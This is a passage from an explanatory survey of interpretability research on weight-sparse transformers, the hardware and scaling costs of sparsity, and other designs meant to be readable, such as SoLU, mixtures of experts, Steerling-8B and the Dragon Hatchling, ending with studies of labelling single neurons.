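They then restore the weight only where the rule is false, which gives a second recovery, v. The rule's score is the smaller of r and 1 − v. A good rule has a high r and a low v, because the weight matters where the rule is true and not elsewhere.

Suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, r is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, v is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule is true for no more than half of the tokens. A rule that was true for a random 40% of the tokens would score only about 0.4.

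They applied this test to randomly chosen nonzero weights from one of OpenAI's sparse models, one sparse and one dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The strictest version also requires confidence that the rule scores better than an uninformative one on text not used to write it.

| Model | Weights with a rule that passes the strict test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
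| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. The share of explainable weights is more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other.

The abstract of the study's July 2026 version gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. That range counts weights whose rules also work on new text, even if the result could have come from a lucky sample. The earlier version, which used a single check on new text, gave 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The strict test lowers all the figures, but it eliminates most of the dense models' successes while leaving a substantial share of the sparse models'.

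Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight on ten separate samples of text. Differences between the weights themselves accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in scores for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia-70m, so about half of the apparent differences between Pythia's weights depended on which text was sampled.

The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the percentages. When a different language model wrote the rules, the share of interpretable weights changed by as much as 30 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same. The sparse models also have an advantage because each of their few weights tends to have a larger effect, which makes it easier to explain. For the weakest weights, random noise hides any pattern.

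Some weights fail only because the rules are too simple, so the true share of explainable weights could be higher. For a weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Most of the rules that passed were about one token or its immediate neighbours, and the method could not handle rules about the meaning of a whole sentence.

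Individual weights can also show what a neuron's label leaves out. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron appears to detect verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on these verbs, others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" is accurate, but it does not explain how the neuron distinguishes them from verbs of thought.

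Even a perfect rule for a weight would explain only when the weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. The test also removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. If two weights can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing either one changes little, and neither may get a rule even though the model depends on at least one of them.

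## Why have weight-sparse language models stayed small?

Wider weight-sparse models made better predictions with smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues describe their models as "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both problems.

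The amount of computation required makes the size limit harder to get past. Suppose a layer has as many neurons as inputs, and each neuron keeps ten connections. If each neuron is still limited to ten, having ten times as many connections requires ten times as many neurons, each with ten times as many possible inputs. The layer's table of weights is then 100 times as large, and so is the amount of computation if the computer has to process the zeros too. Keeping the same width and giving each neuron 100 connections would take less computation, but it makes the circuits larger.

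### Why zeros save so little time

Language models mostly run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The fastest parts of a GPU, its tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues put the tensor cores of Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip at about 60 trillion.

To keep the tensor cores busy, the chip copies a solid block of weights from its main memory into a small, fast memory next to them. It could save time by skipping blocks that contain only zeros, but when the nonzero weights are scattered, there are almost no such blocks. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 128 weights averages about 16 nonzero weights, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 13 million.

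The alternative is to store only the nonzero weights, each with its row and column number, and multiply them one by one on the slower parts of the chip. Take a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron keeps ten connections:

| How the GPU runs the layer | Numbers stored | Multiplications per token | Speed-up, if every part runs at its peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, with the zeros left in place | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1 |
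| Slower parts, nonzero weights only | 300,000 | 100,000 | about 61 |
| Tensor cores, if they could process only nonzero weights | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Memory falls by a factor of more than 300, but most of the thousandfold saving in time disappears. Real chips also fall short of their peak speeds, especially when they fetch scattered numbers. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) reports timings for 100 training steps on a layer of exactly this size. With 99% zeros, a new method called SNACK was 17 times as fast as a dense layer with the zeros left in place, although it processed only a hundredth as many weights. This speedup is still larger than the peak speeds would suggest, probably because fetching fewer weights from memory also saves time.

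SNACK trains only the nonzero weights, but the method of Gao and colleagues must also compute an adjustment for every zero weight, because any of them may become nonzero at the next step. This limits how much sparsity can speed up training. Each step computes the layer's outputs, the error signal for the layer before it, and the adjustments to the weights. Sparse weights speed up the first two, but the third requires multiplying two dense matrices. If the three calculations normally take equally long, sparsity can make the whole step at most three times as fast.

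Sparse training has other drawbacks. Adam, the standard training algorithm that the team used, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the models learned less well when the team discarded most of these. The models lose their connections gradually, so they spend much of their training far from their final sparsity. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training.

Better engineering could remove some of the penalty. Gao and colleagues trained without fast sparse routines, partly because rewriting their code would have slowed down their experiments. Drori's version of the code, described in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trains about three times as fast. But Gao and colleagues think scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for sparsity. Such a chip would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic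 unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units.

### Attempts to speed up sparse models

Most research on fast sparse models aims to save money and uses far milder sparsity than readability seems to require. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, note that developers can usually set only about 50% of a language model's weights to zero without harming its quality. At that level, no existing GPU routine for scattered zeros was faster than dense multiplication, so they designed a better one. In the layer described above, 50% zeros would leave each neuron with 5,000 connections instead of ten.

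More zeros make it easier for sparse multiplication to be faster than dense multiplication, but processing many tokens at once makes it harder. *High Performance Unstructured SpMM Computation Using Tensor Cores* (2024) tested a table whose nonzero numbers were all in a band along the diagonal, which is much easier to process than a scattered pattern. The sparse routine was faster than dense multiplication above 78% zeros when it multiplied the table by 8 columns of numbers, but only above 96% when there were 128 columns.

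GPUs handle regular patterns of zeros better than irregular ones. Some Nvidia chips have special support for the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In measurements from *SlideSparse* (2026), using this pattern made the layers of a small Llama model 1.16 to 2 times as fast, depending mainly on how many tokens the chip processed at once.

In *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026) train models in which the sparse part of each weight table consists of whole blocks. They found that scattered zeros saved memory but made models slower. Imposing a regular pattern after training could badly damage a model, so they impose it during training. Blocks might make models harder to interpret, though, because all the neurons in a block share the same inputs, whether or not they need them. Mixtures of experts, the kind of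 sparsity the largest models use, are fast for a similar reason to blocks, because the router skips whole experts.

Sparse activations also save less time than their sparsity suggests. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models that had dense weights but in which more than 99% of the MLP activations were zero, with little effect on performance. Even with new routines written to exploit this sparsity, the models ran at most 20.5% faster and trained at most 21.9% faster.

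New chips may eventually help. *Onyx*, by Koul, Hsu and colleagues, describes a research chip for both sparse and dense calculations. Human Progress' *Better hardware could turn zeros into AI heroes* quotes a Stanford University team whose chip for such work used a seventieth of the energy of an ordinary processor (CPU) and was eight times as fast on average. But large language models run on GPUs, which are much faster than CPUs at this work. The chip company Cerebras reports in *Harnessing the power of sparsity for large GPT AI models* that its hardware sped up the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with zeros scattered among its weights. Cerebras then finished the training with dense weights, so the final model was no longer sparse.

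### What scaling laws predict

Even on ideal hardware, a sparse model is only worth training if its nonzero weights do more than the same number of weights in a dense model. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, measured this advantage in language and image transformers with up to 87.5% zeros. Their formula for the loss is

L = (a(1 − S)ᵇ + c) / Nᵈ + (e/D)ᶠ + g

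where S is the share of weights that are zero, N is the number of nonzero weights and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. For a given N, more zeros lower the first term by the same proportion in small and large models, but with diminishing returns. The formula also gave a close prediction for a language model with nearly seven times as many nonzero weights as any used to fit it.

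In the language model results, the extra computation that sparsity requires quickly outgrows its benefit. The last column is the total number of weights divided by the size of an equally good dense model, which is roughly how many times as much computation the sparse model needs if the computer can't skip any zeros.

| Zeros | Total weights per nonzero weight | Dense weights that each nonzero weight is worth | Extra computation |
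|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.59 | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 4 | 2.16 | 1.9 times |
| 87.5% | 8 | 2.63 | 3.0 times |

If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and each nonzero weight is worth between 1 and 10 dense weights, the model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a comparable dense model, which is the penalty that Gao and colleagues report. This is only a rough check, since Frantar and colleagues fitted their formula to much milder sparsity. When they kept just 1 weight in 64, the results were sometimes slightly worse.

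The benefit of sparsity also depends on how long a model is trained. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, 50% sparsity became the best choice for language models after somewhat less than three times the training that is most efficient for a dense model, assuming the computer could skip every zero. If it could skip none during training, the figure rose to about 70 times. The regular patterns that GPUs handle well were less useful at higher sparsity. Keeping one weight in every group of four made each nonzero weight worth only 1.62 dense weights, compared with 2.16 when the zeros could be anywhere.

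*The Journey Matters* (2025) proposes a simpler rule for models that start dense and become sparse: their final loss depends on their average number of weights during training. In each of four pairs, a sparse and a dense model with the same average reached similar losses. The models of Gao and colleagues typically go from fully dense to 1 weight in 1,000 over the first half of training, so on average they have about a quarter of their weights. By this rule, they should match a dense model a quarter of their total size and need only about four times its computation. The reported penalty is at least 25 times larger, so either the rule fails at such extreme sparsity or something else, such as the inactive neurons, accounts for much of it.

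### Bridges to dense models

Making an existing dense model sparse often takes less training than starting from scratch. Frantar and colleagues found that making a trained image model 50% or 75% sparse took less than a quarter of the data needed to train an equally good sparse model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed all but about 0.4% of the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without raising their loss. However, their method doesn't remove any of the MLP neurons' connections.

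Gao and colleagues also tried to use a small sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into those of the sparse model, and a decoder, which does the reverse. A bridge works like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the residual channels of another language model. That model has few enough connections for a person to follow them from layer to layer.

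The training program minimises the sum of four losses:

- The sparse model's ordinary loss on the next token.
- The translation error, which is the squared difference between each model's activations and the bridge's version of them, relative to their size.
- The dense-to-sparse loss. The dense model processes the text up to some layer, an encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the prediction. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this prediction and the dense model's own.
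- The sparse-to-dense loss, which is the same with the sparse model going first.

The KL divergence is 0 when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if the dense model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the combined model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense parts. A four-layer model has eight parts, so there are 256 mixtures, but these losses cover only the 16 that switch between models at most once.

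The team tested the bridges by editing the dense model through the sparse one. They gave the models code with a double-quoted string and chose a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They then calculated how much this channel would change if the string were single-quoted, and used the bridge to turn that difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

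In another test, the researchers edited a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon in Python. The edit made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a new line belongs, but the effect was weaker.

These results show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that affect the intended behaviour. But the team chose both channels by hand, and a direction can change a model's output without being part of the circuit that normally produces it. For the sparse circuit to explain the dense model, changes to other parts of the circuit would have to carry over too. The circuit would also have to predict the dense model's mistakes on unfamiliar text, because two models can agree on all their training data and still work differently. Finally, the sparse model must actually use the circuit, and Drori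 showed that pruning does not guarantee this.

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Tokens that are hard for one to predict tend to be hard for the other, and this correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are hard for any model, however it works. Both kinds of model also made mistakes on the long lists of brackets. This is better evidence, because the team had predicted the mistake from the sparse circuit.

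Gao and colleagues hope to build a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If larger models reuse the kinds of circuit found in smaller ones, this model would show researchers what to look for in them. But to explain everything a frontier model does through bridges, the sparse model would have to be about as capable as the frontier model, so researchers would again face the cost of training a large sparse model.

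"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests training a bridged sparse model on one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would take much less computation, and the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The training examples would have to cover the behaviour well, which is easy for quotation marks but much harder for deception, because a model might deceive people in ways the examples don't include. Deceiving someone may also require knowing what they believe and what they are likely to check, so a sparse model of deception alone might still have to be large.

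## Do other designs meant to be readable hold up in larger models?

Weight-sparse models are inefficient because GPUs cannot skip scattered zeros. Several other designs keep most of the weights and aim for readability by changing how neurons activate, which neurons process each token, how neurons connect while the model processes its input, or what the model must compute just before its output. These designs run efficiently on ordinary GPUs, so people have trained them at much larger sizes. But each neuron can still affect thousands of others, so even when a neuron is readable, the circuit it belongs to may not be.

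### Activation functions that favour single neurons

Shortly before they published the toy model of superposition, researchers at Anthropic tried to get readable neurons by changing a single formula. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

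Here xᵢ is the weighted sum that reaches one neuron, and the denominator adds up exp(x) for every neuron in the layer. If a layer has four neurons and their sums are 4, 1, 4 and 1, their activations are about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. Because strong neurons suppress weak ones, a feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons nearly disappears. This favors assigning features to single neurons during training.

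With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the spread. With both changes, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. Training slowed by less than 1%.

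To measure readability, some of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages with its activations highlighted. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model, across five model sizes.

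In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest models, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%, or 25 neurons against 20. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues do not know why the advantage shrank. The largest model's neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which may take more than two minutes to recognise. SoLU may also work differently in very deep networks. In the ordinary models, the share of readable neurons was about the same with 64 layers as with one, so by this test, their neurons did not become harder to label as the models grew.

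But this is a weak test, and the team later became more pessimistic about it. Like some neurons in the toy networks, a neuron may seem to respond to a single thing only because nobody checked its weaker activations. SoLU makes this more likely, so some of the improvement may come from how the team measured readability.

The layer normalisation adds to the problem, because it restores some of what SoLU suppresses. This calculation for a layer of four neurons compares a feature that has its own neuron with a weaker one spread over two:

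| Feature | Sums | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Spread over two neurons | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The spread-out feature's largest activation starts at a quarter of the other feature's. SoLU reduces this ratio to a tenth, and normalisation then raises it to more than half. Later layers receive the normalised activations, but the researchers judged the neurons by their activations before normalisation, where the spread-out feature is easy to miss. Rescaling caused a similar problem in Drori's pruned circuits.

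One researcher looked for such hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this label. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the label after normalisation than before. The sorting was not blind, so he may have been biased, but the team thought the difference was too striking to dismiss.

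Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features more readable while making others even harder to find than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might think they had seen every feature. Elhage and colleagues also counted the experiment as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalisation allowed them again. However, they originally added normalisation to make training easier, which could explain some of the recovery.

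### Mixtures of experts

Many of the largest language models are already mixtures of experts, so if this design made neurons readable, developers would not have to give up any capability. The design makes room for more neurons, which should reduce superposition. Each expert also receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons have fewer kinds of input to distinguish.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) cites two mixtures of experts designed to be readable, Monet and MoE-X. Monet, which Park, Ahn and colleagues presented in 2025, uses very many tiny experts, each meant to have a single meaning. MoE-X keeps few neurons active within each expert, and its router favours the experts with the sparsest activations.

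Ordinary mixtures of experts may also have more readable neurons than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers used to detect a concept from the activations of a few neurons. If a concept is spread over dozens of neurons, a probe that uses only one should do badly. Single-neuron probes often did badly in dense models but often scored close to the maximum in mixtures of experts, where results also varied less from concept to concept.

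These probes show that a neuron carries information about a concept, but not that it responds only to that concept. For example, a neuron that responds to both French text and chess moves would detect French perfectly in a test that compares French with English, and the test would not reveal its response to chess. A mixture of experts may also have an advantage because it has more neurons, so one of them is more likely to match the concept by chance.

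Another reason to be careful is that, in a November 2026 study by inneratom-ai, neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. The study counted a neuron as selective if its strongest activations fell on only a few different tokens.

For example, a neuron might respond to every verb but belong to an expert that receives only the word "said". Anyone who looks at the expert's inputs will conclude that the neuron detects "said", because the router has removed all the other verbs.

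To see how much this mattered, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the router. In two mixtures of experts, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs. Inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons Goodfire studied. Routing in that model depends much less on which token comes in, so the result may be different.

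The sorting is still a real part of how these models work. As long as the imaginary expert receives only "said", the label "said" correctly predicts when its neuron will activate. But the label describes the router and the neuron together, so an explanation of the neuron has to explain the router too. If further training changed the router, the neuron could begin to respond to other verbs even if its own weights stayed the same.

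Labelling a token's route through the experts may make more sense than labelling the experts themselves. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) takes this view. But in a single layer of Kimi K3, the router can choose a token's 16 experts in about 7 × 10³³ ways, so labelling routes would be practical only if nearly all tokens followed a tiny fraction of them.

### Models that predict through named concepts

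Developers can choose a model's concepts in advance instead of hoping that readable parts will form during training. A concept bottleneck model first estimates which concepts are present in an input and then calculates its answer from those estimates. For example, a model that identifies birds might estimate the shape of the beak and the colour of the wings, then use a weighted sum of those estimates to choose a species.

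The company Guide Labs applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it released in February 2026 and described in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), followed in June.

Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers. After the last one, it has a list of 4,096 numbers, **h**, for each position in the text. An ordinary model would calculate the score of every possible token directly from **h**. Steerling first splits **h** into three parts:

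**h** = **k** + **u** + **r**

The first part, **k**, is a combination of 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs named before training. The second, **u**, is a combination of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The remainder, **r**, is what the concepts do not capture. Each concept has a direction and a strength, like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

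Because the final step is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions of each concept and the remainder. For example, when Steerling advised a user against putting all their savings into one stock, the concept listed as contributing most to part of the answer was "Risk and Danger", followed by "Investing and Capital Markets". The list also included "Small Number Representations".

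The named concepts came from an automated system that tagged millions of documents, merged similar tags and then labelled every passage of the training text. Steerling learned to predict these labels while learning to fill in missing words. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model had to learn which words in a passage expressed each concept.

### How much of Steerling is named?

Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the total contribution to Steerling's predictions, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative. The remainder accounts for the other 12.4%. But the 87.6% includes unnamed concepts, so the share from unnamed components is at least 12.4% and could be much larger. For example, if named concepts add 2 to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts account for 87.5% of the total, but the named ones account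 for only 25%.

People can label some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts that respond to British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These labels are as uncertain as those for sparse autoencoder features, because people also assigned them by examining a trained model.

Guide Labs trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters in its transformer layers, with and without the remainder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the version without it scored about 31% and the version with it 36%, where guessing gives 25%. But when Guide Labs removed the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B, performance on several tests changed only slightly. This may be because Steerling's training had randomly switched off the remainder some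 of the time, which encouraged the model to rely on its concepts.

Even the named concepts may not mean what their names suggest. Guide Labs describes a risk it calls concept leakage, in which a concept's strength comes to carry information other than its label. For example, "Risk and Danger" might be slightly stronger when the next word should be a plural. The name would then be misleading, even though the concept's contribution would still be exact. This risk is more serious than an objection raised in an online discussion of *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the final step, because the scores are sums of their contributions.

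Guide Labs reduced this risk early in training by often replacing the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels. It phased this out in the last stage because those labels aren't available when people use the model. To check the names, it asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the names of a sample of concepts fitted the tokens whose scores each concept raises most. The average was 3.77. These ratings measure whether a concept promotes suitable words, but not whether it also carries other information.

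Guide Labs also tested whether it could control the model by adding a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers, which should have made the model write about that concept. Before the last stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts it tried never became active, however strongly it applied them. Guide Labs concluded that the model had never learned to respond to such changes, and trained it to do so. A direction can therefore have a clear meaning at the output without having the same effect when added to earlier layers.

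After this training, the steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined whether the concept appeared with the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model. Built-in concepts therefore gave Guide Labs no more control over the text than an ordinary instruction, at least on this measure.

### Does the concept module hold up with scale?

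Guide Labs argues that adding concepts carries a small penalty that does not grow with a model's size. To test this, it trained models with and without concepts on the same data. But the direct comparison covers only models much smaller than Steerling-8B. The largest model without concepts used about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training, while Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 760 times as many.

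Small models of this design are also at a disadvantage because their list of concepts is as long as a large model's. The list takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose transformer layers have 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. If the penalty shrinks as models grow, this falling share may be part of the reason, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the constraint itself.

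Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling with six open models from other developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. This is a respectable result given how much less computation Steerling's training used, but the models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not show how much the concepts lowered its score.

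The evidence on readability is more encouraging, because readability as Guide Labs measures it survived the move to 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs tracked four measures in its smaller models, and all four improved with more training computation. It then used these trends to forecast the results for Steerling-8B. The share of the model's prediction that ran through concepts was 87.6%, a little below the forecast of 91.9%, and the average rating of the concepts' names was 3.77 instead of 3.87. The named and unnamed concepts overlapped less than forecast.

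Guide Labs trained the model directly to detect the named concepts, keep the remainder small and prevent overlap, so these measures mostly show whether that training worked. In the final third of Steerling's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry much more of the same information, a problem that earlier trials with small models had not revealed. Guide Labs traced the increase to several training settings, and the last stage of training reduced the overlap by 19%.

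### A language model modelled on the brain

Pathway, an AI company, tried to make the connections between a language model's neurons readable. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents the model, whose connections change as it reads, as those in a brain do.

The Dragon Hatchling has two kinds of connection. Training sets one kind permanently, like the weights of other models. The other kind is temporary and stores information about the current text. When one neuron is active and another is active after it, the temporary connection between them strengthens by the product of their activations. Activations of 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, strengthen it by 0.4. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. The stronger connection helps the first neuron activate the second later in the text.

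These temporary connections do what attention does in a transformer. Activations are never negative, and most are zero. In one small model with 65,536 neurons, Kosowski and colleagues found that 4.0–7.5% of the activations in one layer were nonzero while the model was memorising a random word. When the word was repeated, the figure fell to about 2.5%, which is still about 1,600 active neurons for a very simple task.

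The team trained Dragon Hatchling models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On language and translation tasks, these models performed about as well as transformers with the GPT-2 design, given the same number of parameters and training data. This suggests little or no loss in performance compared with a design from 2019, but it does not show how the Dragon Hatchling would compare with newer designs or at larger sizes.

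The evidence for readable connections comes from a model trained to translate European Parliament debates. Kosowski and colleagues searched its temporary connections for ones that distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found a "currency synapse" that became stronger after the name of a currency and a "country synapse" that did the same for countries. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and its French equivalent, "livre sterling", so it was not just detecting a particular word.

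They then used ChatGPT to write 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. The currency sentence had the higher value in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence. Since these sentences were new, the result is unlikely to be an accident of the original search.

The test does not show that the connection has only one meaning, because a connection that responded to money in general, including budgets and prices, might also have passed. A harder test would include sentences about budgets, or about a pound of butter. The team measured only when the connection became stronger and did not test whether the translation got worse without it.

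A few good examples also don't show how readable a typical connection is. Kosowski and colleagues mapped the permanent connections among 8,192 neurons in a model with 24 million parameters. That many neurons have about 67 million possible connections, so a search could turn up a few clear ones even if most were meaningless.

The permanent connections also share a problem with the residual stream. In the version of the Dragon Hatchling that runs on GPUs, neurons communicate through a shared list of 256 numbers instead of connecting directly. The 67 million connections in the mapped group therefore come from only about 4.2 million parameters, and most of those connections look like random noise. Only 46,820 clearly stood out, fewer than six per neuron.

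A network with six connections per neuron would be far easier to trace than a transformer. Kosowski and colleagues argue that a threshold in the activation function can filter out much of the noise, so the connections left out of this network may matter little. But the 46,820 connections it keeps are only 0.07% of the total, and even 1% of the virtual weights was not enough for Turner and colleagues' small transformer to work. Someone would have to remove the other connections and measure the loss before this sparse network could be treated as an explanation of the model.

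### Labels, circuits or the whole model?

SoLU mainly makes neurons easier to label, but in a one-layer model it also makes it possible to read a neuron's complete rule, meaning what activates it and how it then changes the output. One neuron responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. No later layer uses its activation, so its weights show directly which tokens it makes more likely. It raises the scores of fragments that mix capital and small letters and lowers those of common English words, which makes the model more likely to continue base64 with more base64. Apart from normalisation effects, this is all the neuron does. In a deeper model, the same neuron could also affect the output through many later neurons, and its label would not show how.

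The evidence for mixtures of experts is also about labels, and some of those labels describe how the router sorts inputs as much as they describe the neurons. Probes and selectivity measures don't trace how one expert's output affects the next.

Steerling explains the final step of every prediction, so it covers more than a circuit for one behaviour but in much less depth. It shows that the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed to the advice about savings, but not how the 32 preceding layers computed that concept's relevance. Those layers make up most of the 96% of the model's parameters that lie outside the concept module. The driving controller has the same limitation because it relies on an unexplained image network. Guide Labs' concepts also mostly describe the topic of an answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

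The Dragon Hatchling has labels for only a few connections, but an experiment on combining models gives a hint about the network as a whole. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model to translate between English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then put the neurons of both copies side by side in one model and averaged the parameters not tied to particular neurons. If the two sets of neurons worked independently, the combined model should have kept the abilities of both.

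The combined model worked well in only one direction. For French into English, its loss was 0.40, close to the French copy's 0.36. For English into French, the loss rose from 0.31 to 0.77, and the model mixed French, Spanish and Portuguese in the same sentence. A little further training on all the languages fixed this. Averaging the shared parameters may have contributed to the problem, but the result shows that labels for the separate parts would not have been enough, because each set of neurons could produce text in its own language but nothing in either set determined which language to use when both were present.

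## Are single neurons in large language models readable?

Developers of ordinary large language models do nothing to make individual neurons readable, and in 2023 hardly any neurons seemed to be. Two teams failed to interpret most of the neurons in small language models, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead. Since late 2025, researchers have reported much better results on far larger models. They have better tools, but they also judge neurons by different standards, so the old and new results are not directly comparable.

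### Why researchers gave up on neurons

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes an attempt to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 automatically. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the passages that activated it had in common. A language model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, and a perfect match scores 1.

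Suppose a neuron's activations on "the", "Titanic", "sank" and "quickly" are 0, 9, 3 and 0. The explanation "mentions of the Titanic" might lead to the guesses 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.94, although the explanation missed the weaker activation on "sank".

Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 1 in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, even by this forgiving measure. Cammarata, who started the project when he worked at OpenAI, says about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

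Bricken and colleagues also found the 512 neurons of their one-layer model hard to read. They scored neurons from 0 to 14, and Cammarata reports that the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. What the neurons responded to also seemed to depend partly on chance. When the team trained a second model that differed only in its random start, the activity of a typical neuron had a correlation of just 0.46 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.72 for autoencoder features.

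The team also had a theoretical reason to expect polysemantic neurons, even without superposition. Suppose a text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and a different token follows each. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

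Researchers applied the same labelling method to things other than single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, used language models to explain autoencoder features.

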